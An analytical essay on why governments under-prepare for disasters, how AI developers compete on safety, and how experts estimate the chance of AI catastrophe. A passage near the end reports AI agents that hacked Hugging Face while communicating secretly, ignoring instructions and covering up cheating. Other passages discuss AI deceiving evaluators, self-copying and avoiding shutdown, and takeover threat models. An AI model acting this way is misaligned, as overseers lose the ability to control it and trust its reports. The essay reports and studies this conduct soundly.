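Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they compared the results in about 3,100 American counties to federal disaster spending there over the previous three years, adjusting for each county's usual leanings and for national swings.

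Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, so spending the same $27,000 on preparedness could save the country about $400,000. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

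The $15 figure is an average for past projects, so the next project might do less good, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. It is also imprecise, since the standard error of the underlying estimate allows values from about $3 to $27, but preparedness looks worthwhile even at $3.

Preparedness projects earned no votes even when they started and finished within one presidential term. This suggests that voters don't ignore preparedness because of delay alone, with benefits arriving years later under another president. A more promising clue is that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not relief for public purposes such as clearing debris. People may reward money they receive, whatever they think of prevention.

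Voters may also not have noticed the preparedness spending. In the three years before the 2004 election it came to 53 cents per person, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly aimed at terrorism.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short challenge the view that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran another survey in 2023. When people had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most also favoured spending more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. In referendums, measures to fund disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

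These results are compatible with the election data. Survey respondents can be told what each candidate spent on prevention, and referendum voters know which project they are voting on. In a presidential election, hardly anyone knows who paid for the flood wall, whereas a relief cheque arrives while the disaster is still in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

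Short argues that officials who expect no reward for prevention are mistaken. This goes further than his evidence, since the presidents in the earlier study got no detectable reward. A more accurate claim is that officials might win votes for prevention if they publicised it.

### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

An official who strengthens a levee against a flood with a 1% yearly chance has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without seeing that flood. Even if the flood comes and the levee holds, people may see little sign of the damage it prevented. This problem is often called the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for measures that benefit a population greatly but do little for each person in it.

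The best-known dispute of this kind is over the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing, according to The Conversation, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put the cost at nearly £400 billion. When the date arrived, only minor problems occurred.

A quiet New Year is almost no evidence of whether the money was well spent. If the danger was real and the repairs had a 95% chance of working, the chance of a quiet night was 95%, compared with 100% if there was never any danger. Someone who was undecided between those views beforehand should have been almost as undecided afterwards.

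Both sides therefore argued about places that had done little to prepare. Russia and South Korea had few problems, which suggests that much of the work elsewhere was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin concluded that, in retrospect, most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The market research company IDC put the waste at $70 billion, less than a quarter of the $300 billion total.

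Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, called IDC's reasoning flawed, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. Logan said the countries IDC had looked at, such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, depended much less on technology than New Zealand did. His objection is reasonable for Vietnam but weak for South Korea, which also relied heavily on technology.

A comparison within one country avoids some of this difficulty. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that many small businesses and schools decided to fix faults only if they appeared, while programmers at large organisations found and repaired many bugs. The small businesses fared well, which suggests that waiting was reasonable for them. This is weaker evidence about banks, which had far more complicated systems. Small businesses may also have been using software that its makers had already repaired for everyone.

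Quiggin notes that almost no peer-reviewed research assessed how serious the problem was or compared the costs and benefits of different responses. Some of the evidence would have been cheap to collect. An organisation could have copied an unrepaired system, set the clock forward to 2000 and recorded what failed. Faults recorded before the date are much better evidence of the danger than a lack of failures after the repairs.

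### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource each have a reason to take too much. Fishing crews may empty a lake this way, but they can also see the catch shrinking each year and agree on limits. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, describes a different problem, in which a catastrophe is so rare that societies get no such practice. He identifies three causes:

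- **Unavailability.** People have no example to recall, so the danger doesn't come to mind.
- **Mass numbing.** A vast number of victims fails to move people in proportion.
- **Underdeterrence.** Lawsuits and prison sentences come after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could destroy the courts too.

Air safety improves partly because investigators examine each crash and airlines change what they do. After a disaster that ended civilisation, there would be no investigators to work out what went wrong. Wiener therefore thinks the best argument for acting early is that we cannot learn from experience of such disasters, rather than that they are uncertain. We can often rely on trial and error to deal with an uncertain danger that harms a few people at a time.

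He also suggests that experts worry more than the public about rare global risks and less about familiar ones. AI may be an exception, since many Americans already tell pollsters they see a high risk of extinction from it.

Governments may discount expert warnings. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo 2022) models an expert who cares only about everyone's welfare and advises many parties whose activities add to a shared harm, but who can't verify the advice. If 100 equal countries each bear 1% of the damage, each has too little reason to cut back, so the expert is tempted to exaggerate. The countries know this and disregard the warning. Colo shows that the expert can't convey any information when there are many contributors or when the damage is not severe. This result depends on the advice being impossible to check, which gives analysts another reason to publish their data and calculations.

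### Spending too much on small risks

Governments also overspend on some dangers. Kuran and Sunstein attribute part of this to "availability cascades", in which some people come to believe in a danger because others seem to, and some people say they believe in it to fit in. Each person who speaks up makes the danger seem more credible to the next. Activists can start a cascade deliberately, and sometimes this leads to useful regulation.

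In 1999 James Hamilton and W. Kip Viscusi examined 150 sites in Superfund, the US federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. They estimated that the work at the majority of sites would prevent less than one-tenth of a cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented. Clean-ups have other benefits, such as usable land, but the same money could have saved many more lives elsewhere.

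Money can also go to the wrong measure against a real danger. In 2008 Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared two American precautions against aircraft hijackings. They estimated that air marshals cost $900 million a year and saved about five lives, or $180 million per life, while stronger cockpit doors cost $40 million and saved about 50, or $800,000 per life. The estimates of lives saved depend on guesses about how often attackers would otherwise succeed and how much each measure helps. But even if marshals saved ten times as many people as estimated, the doors would still be far better value.

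*High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, describes underpreparation before a catastrophe and overreaction afterwards. A budget increase after a disaster therefore isn't good evidence that officials had neglected the risk before, or that they are spending the right amount now.

### Competition between AI developers

An AI developer that slows down for safety loses customers and staff, while everyone shares the benefit. Slowing down may not even make the world much safer. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, which makes the overall chance 3.9%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the overall chance falls to 3.0%. But if the others hurry to win its customers and their individual risks rise to 1.33%, the overall chance stays at 3.9%.

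Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The four-developer example supports that policy only if rivals would become more dangerous. Nobody has measured how they would react, and a pause might instead persuade others to stop or convince legislators that the danger is serious. Any developer can also make the same argument, which favours its commercial interests. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer a general pause.

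Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Coordinating the pace is much harder, because each company gains by going faster than it agreed to, and competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit production.

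Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need a slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Other companies have also paused, including OpenAI after its agents broke into another company's systems. These delays show that developers will sometimes give up time for safety. They are weaker evidence that developers would do the same to prevent a global disaster, because a developer can expect to pay for the damage to a hacked customer but not for most of the damage from such a disaster.

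The Associated Press reported that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Countries face the same difficulty as companies. If the United States restrained its developers and China did not, some of the risk might just move abroad. But that is as much a reason for the two countries to reach an agreement as it is for going faster. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but they have not agreed on limits.

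### Changing the incentives

Remedies differ in what they give a developer to worry about, and when.

| Remedy | What changes for the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | It pays for harm afterwards | It can't pay more than it owns |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays for risk in advance, and pays less if it is careful | Insurers may be unable to price or cover the worst losses |
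| Mandatory audits, as in Illinois's SB 315 | Outsiders may discover poor safeguards | Auditors need access, skill and independence |
| Fines under the European Union's AI Act | It pays for breaking a rule, even if no harm follows | The rules may miss the real danger |
| Voluntary accords | It risks its reputation if it breaks a promise | Nobody can enforce them |

Liability is useful for harms a company can afford to pay for, but it cannot deter extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. For losses too large for the company but not for the state, a government could add a tax equal to the expected damage the company couldn't pay for. The chemical company would owe $9.9 million a year without safeguards and $1.98 million with them, so it would install them, and no insurer would need $10 billion. However, the government would have to estimate the probability of an accident, and for AI,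 estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

*Pricing Externalities* recommends, as a compromise, compulsory insurance for dangerous research up to a large, explicit cap, with public money to help insurers model the risk if necessary. Insurers already model terrorism and pandemics. A cap would leave the worst losses uninsured, as the Price-Anderson Act does, but researchers would at least pay something for the danger they create.

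Regulators can fine and audit developers without estimating the chance of catastrophe or waiting for one. The same rules apply to competitors, so a careful developer loses less business to a careless one. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If breaking a rule would save that company €500 million, the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay it is above one in three. Audits can make getting caught more likely, and could also give insurers some of the data they lack.

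Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. It could still help if each company wants to be careful and mainly fears that the others won't be. In that case the companies need reliable evidence of what their rivals are doing, which they will get only if the auditors publish their findings.

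## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI

How much AI developers should give up for safety depends partly on how likely their technology is to cause a catastrophe. Published estimates range from far below 1% to near certainty, partly because people are estimating different things. Some estimate the chance that everyone dies, others the chance that humans lose control of their future, and one panel of experts counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe.

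### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long forecasting tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the newest survey results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds.

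Individual estimates got more attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), responded that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he sees "about a 50% chance we all die".

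Paul Christiano, who used to run AI safety work for the US government, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter gave 1% or more | Tournament |
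| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% | Tournament |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No deadline | Median 10%; mean 18.3% | Email survey |
| 272 AI risk specialists, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable harm | Five years | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | Delphi study |
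| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Personal judgement |
| Irving, 2026 | AI kills all humans | No deadline | About 50% | Personal judgement |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, with or without extinction | No deadline | About 50%, if nobody slows down or takes extra care | Personal judgement |

The Delphi figure isn't comparable with the others because it counts much smaller losses as catastrophes. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and the damage from Fukushima came close to that amount. Saeri and colleagues point out that participants in the forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

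The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the same disaster could count under several headings. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

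Many other public figures have stated their p(doom), a personal guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so two people who both say 20% may still disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

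### How researchers collect the numbers

Because nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions with known answers, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that the best way to guess what others will say is to work out the truth, which is doubtful when there is little evidence. Participants also earned money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

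AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Even so, about 760 published researchers, or 51% of the 1,489 who answered some version of the extinction question, put the chance at 10% or more, so the concern isn't confined to a few insiders. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

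The answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. The researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single answer.

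In the Delphi study, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that companies and governments would take no extra precautions against AI risks, and then assuming they would take practical and affordable ones. The average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. These averages hide sharp disagreement. If nine experts gave catastrophe 5 points each and a tenth gave it 95, the average would be 14%, well above the estimates of nine of the ten. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and some had nominated themselves, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues.

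### How accurate the forecasters have been

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. We can't check this for extinction, but the tournament also included questions with answers due within a few years.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts for four of its questions about AI progress. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened that July. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more than experts.

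The four questions covered the same technology over the same three years, so their results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. On the wider set of resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to how high people put the risk of extinction. We therefore can't use the results to judge whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate. They matter most for forecasters who gave a low figure mainly because they thought powerful AI was far away, since that reason is now weaker.

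AI researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. In Portfolio's comparison of the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. People who expect a technology too late may also misjudge its dangers, but the dates alone don't show whether they overestimate or underestimate those dangers.

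Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are specialists without a forecasting record, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In geopolitics, where forecasters get frequent feedback, people trained in forecasting tend to predict better than subject experts, but specialists did better on AI progress.

### The case against using the numbers

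Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all these figures. They argued this in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reissued it in October 2026 because talk of p(doom) had become so influential. They argue that a probability can be justified to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

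A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases is relevant to whether anyone can build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or would lose control of it.

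A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts nobody has seen. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. Even if their estimates were right, we would not know whether people could control the resulting AI.

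That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that, after months of discussion, a high estimate among the tournament's AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among its superforecasters. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

When we can't check a judgement, we often rely on the person's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor say this fails for rare events, because overestimating them hardly worsens a forecaster's score under common scoring rules. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so if an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% loses only 0.0001 more points than one who said 1 in 1,000,000. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability,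 but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts under this rule to show reliably that the first is better, and about a hundred million under another popular rule.

These totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and luck outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions under the second rule, they would need roughly 100,000, of which about 1,000 would concern events with a true chance below 1%. A direct check needs fewer questions. If someone assigned 1% to each of 300 separate events and none happened, the rule of three would suggest that 1% was too high. This check can detect people who habitually exaggerate the chances of rare events, but nobody has a record of 300 resolved questions that resemble extinction from AI, so the objection still holds in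 practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will transform the world, and people who worry about extinction are drawn to forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the people asking for restrictions should have to justify them.

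That last step depends on their view that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that officials must be able to explain the numbers behind a costly policy. They don't object to private forecasting, or to forecasts of nearer events such as job losses. The preface to the reissue of AI as Normal Technology accepts that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone, but says that today's figures are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

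### Doing without a number

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone in this dispute is making forecasts. Calling the risk "negligible" is a forecast too, but one that nobody can score. Words can also hide large disagreements. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 30%.

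Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000,000 and another who puts it at 10%. Both consider the possibility that AI will help someone black out the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 1 in 1,000. The believer would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they already thought such a blackout 80% likely.

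The sceptic's numbers don't fit together. A 1% chance of coming to believe in a 1 in 1,000 risk already implies a risk today of at least:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

This is ten times what the sceptic claimed. The believer's numbers are consistent if the estimate would fall to about 9.2% without a blackout. Hickman seems not to have noticed the error, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "negligible".

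She also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which had no obvious set of comparable cases. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. These forecasts were useful, but one success is little evidence that forecasters are well calibrated, and war between neighbours has far more precedents than extinction.

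A reader of the original essay also pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. They can fairly answer that people who want to restrict others carry a heavier burden of proof. But that principle only addresses which side should prevail when the evidence is poor, and it doesn't make the danger smaller.

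Declining to give a number doesn't always imply a particular probability. An official who rejects a pause on AI development may think the risk is tiny, or that it is large but a pause wouldn't reduce it. Another reader noted that p(doom) mixes the question of how large the risk is with the question of whether action would reduce it. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 50% without new precautions and 5% with them, and that governments are equally likely to act or not. This person's p(doom) is 27.5%, but a government deciding whether to act needs to know the 45-point difference between the two estimates. Christiano's conditional estimate and the two scenarios in the Delphi study are more helpful for that decision than the other figures in the table.

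A wide range of estimates can still justify action. In the main case of Charles Jones's model, spending on safety becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.33%, so anyone whose whole range is above that has a reason to spend. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is just above that threshold, but it might fall below if adjusted for timing, because it covers the period to 2100 while Jones assumed a danger ten years away. Whether expensive measures are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the estimate. Cheap measures have a lower threshold, and the two sides disagree less about them, because Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

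AI researchers may be reaching decisions without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Choosing the middle of a range

According to Glavred, a Ukrainian news site relaying Irving's comments to the Express, he used to say only that the risk was between 10% and 90%, because he didn't trust himself to be more exact. He then decided that the honest thing was to give the middle, 50%. In his essay he wrote that he is "not claiming precision".

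Using 50%, the midpoint of 10% and 90%, does little harm, although it looks like the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor object to. The method that the Reactor Safety Study used for its control rods, multiplying the two figures and taking the square root, gives 30%. Hardly any policy would be right at one of these estimates and wrong at the other.

The method matters much more for someone with a lower and wider range, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 10%. The halfway point is about 5%, the square-root method gives about 1 in 3,200, and the average is 0.9% if every tenfold step in the range is equally likely. All three are "the middle" in some sense, but the largest is about 160 times the smallest.

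The bottom of Irving's range is therefore the contestable part of his estimate. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, well below his minimum of 10%. He argues that AI's abilities, AI's motives and human choices are all unsettled, and that we can't expect to settle them in time. That is a good reason for a wide range, but a further argument is needed to show that the range shouldn't extend below 10%.

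Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to happen, and for each we can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 90%. There are 32 equally likely combinations. In 26 of them the overall risk is below 1%, but the average over all 32 is 3.1%, and more than half of that average comes from the one combination in which every chance is 90%. Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not under 3%.

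Someone deciding today can't tell the combinations apart, so they should still use the average to calculate the expected loss. The example is a better argument for research, because finding out that just one of the five chances is really 10% would cut the average from 3.1% to 0.6%.

### Is this a dispute about low probabilities?

If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in a decade would mean about a 1 in 95 chance each year. The AI experts' 3% by 2100 would mean about 1 in 2,500, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 20,000. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, since it depends on when much more capable systems arrive, but yearly figures make it easier to see how far apart the estimates are.

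None of these estimates is as small as the chances philosophers discuss in Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' median is 38 times the 1 in 10,000 that Buffon thought a sensible person could ignore. If the risk were 10%, almost any decision rule would call for a large effort to reduce it, provided the effort could work. The argument is then about whether the evidence makes 10% credible.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000,000, the argument is about whether to count the risk at all. Anyone who says that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies drastic action has to defend that decision rule. If they say the chance is 10%, they have to defend the estimate. Campaigners sometimes switch between these claims when challenged. Sceptics also confuse the two when they dismiss a claim of 10% as Pascal's mugging, because even if the estimate is wrong, 10% is not a tiny chance.

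### Each side's diagnosis of the other

People who think the risk is high often say that others dismiss it for psychological reasons. In a 2008 essay on judging global risks, Yudkowsky argued that human extinction doesn't come easily to mind because nobody has experienced it, and that the subject makes people think as if they were discussing a story. Ideas familiar from films can also seem too absurd to examine.

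The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because it might bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He compares this reluctance with never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because someone had told him it turned its readers into vegetarians. He now thinks his old arguments against the danger were the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He remains very uncertain about the size of the risk.

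Gowers's candid account shows that avoidance can keep an intelligent person from looking at the arguments, but one person's account doesn't show how common this is among sceptics. Some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have clearly looked at the arguments.

Sceptics argue that vivid stories of extinction crowd out the question of how likely it is. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, AI as Normal Technology's follow-up to the reissued essay, argues that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they draw attention away from better-supported dangers. Its main example is that Coxon's resignation got far more coverage than the hacking by AI agents that summer. But it agrees with the other side that societies badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes such as pandemics, and that the possibility of AI agents disabling much of the internet is worth studying.

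The philosopher David Thorstad makes the charge of exaggeration in more detail in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, where he argues that prominent estimates for several extinction risks, including AI, go well beyond the evidence. He has also questioned whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating, because in many fields each new advance takes more research than the last. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares the warnings with the environmental movement's predictions of apocalypse, and recommends examining the specific ways AI could cause disaster. That advice is sound, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

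There is little evidence that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to immediate harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, stories about catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about immediate harms. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 AI safety papers published up to November 2023, which Kasirzadeh carried out with a colleague. Only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Extinction therefore didn't dominate the research by then, though Kasirzadeh thinks it had come to dominate public discussion. She warns that this can lead lawmakers to suspect that the risks are science fiction, and wants unlikely catastrophes considered alongside dangers that engineers can already measure.

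Both diagnoses could be right about different people. But neither shows how large the risk is, because someone can reach a true belief for a bad reason. Extinction doesn't become more or less likely because Gowers is reluctant or Coxon's resignation was dramatic. In 2008, Yudkowsky similarly advised anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to look for factual errors first, and he thought the psychology hardly matters if there are none.

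### What would change their minds

Arguments about how AI works are more useful than arguments about motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that intelligence isn't a single power that can grow without limit, and that any system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has plainly been more intelligent than the last, and that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019. His point about progress is strong, but better models could still be controllable, so his reply doesn't establish a high chance of catastrophe.

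Today's accident record can't show how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the ones people are worried about. People who disagree about the risk from advanced AI can still agree that present models are unable to take over.

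We could learn more from near misses, but people disagree about how to interpret them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, they communicated secretly, ignored instructions and covered up their cheating. Christiano and Wiblin say this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take full control. According to Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, but there is still reason for concern.

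An event like this should change minds only if one side expected it more than the other did. Both sides need to state their expectations in advance, because afterwards each can say that the event fits what it always believed.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for several weeks to look for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement about the risk from AI. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimates of the risk if the answer were yes, and the worried group would lower theirs if it were no. But even the best questions would close only a small part of the gap between the two groups' estimates, because the groups differed more generally about how quickly the world changes and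 how well people cope.

Sceptics should become more worried if AI agents began to treat human supervisors as obstacles, or if AI systems kept deceiving people despite repeated attempts to train them not to. People who expect catastrophe should become less worried if developers could predict how new systems would behave before training them, or if more capable systems proved easier to supervise over several generations. Passing a few tests would be weaker evidence of safety, because a system capable of deceiving its evaluators might also pass.

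## Judging a claim that an AI system's risk is low

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) rated the danger from misalignment as "very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic rated that danger "low" in a report on its models up to mid-July. The system card has more than 190 pages on the model's abilities, safeguards and test results. Developers publish these cards with major new models, and outsiders often have little else to go on when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

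### What the rating covers

Anthropic is rating the danger from an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide what it is doing. Such a system might do something that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers wouldn't count unless it had that effect. Anthropic has a separate rating for the danger of people using its models to make weapons. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August rating also leaves out the risk from models the company has yet to build.

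The card gives no probability for "very low", and Anthropic has used the phrase for more than one level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026 Anthropic decided that the risk had been higher since a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but kept calling it "very low". In June, the summary of its card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, described the risk as "low" while the body of the card said "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Readers would have been more likely to notice a discrepancy between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 than a missing "very".

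Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating in August. According to thezvi, the company thought its detailed argument still supported "very low" for the scenarios it had analysed, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The higher rating may therefore reflect less trust in its own analysis, rather than models behaving worse than it had thought. Ord and colleagues recommend making this kind of allowance for doubt about an analysis.

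The two ratings also cover different models. The August report includes Model 2, an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The report's coverage ends nine days before the release of Opus 5.

### Who checked it

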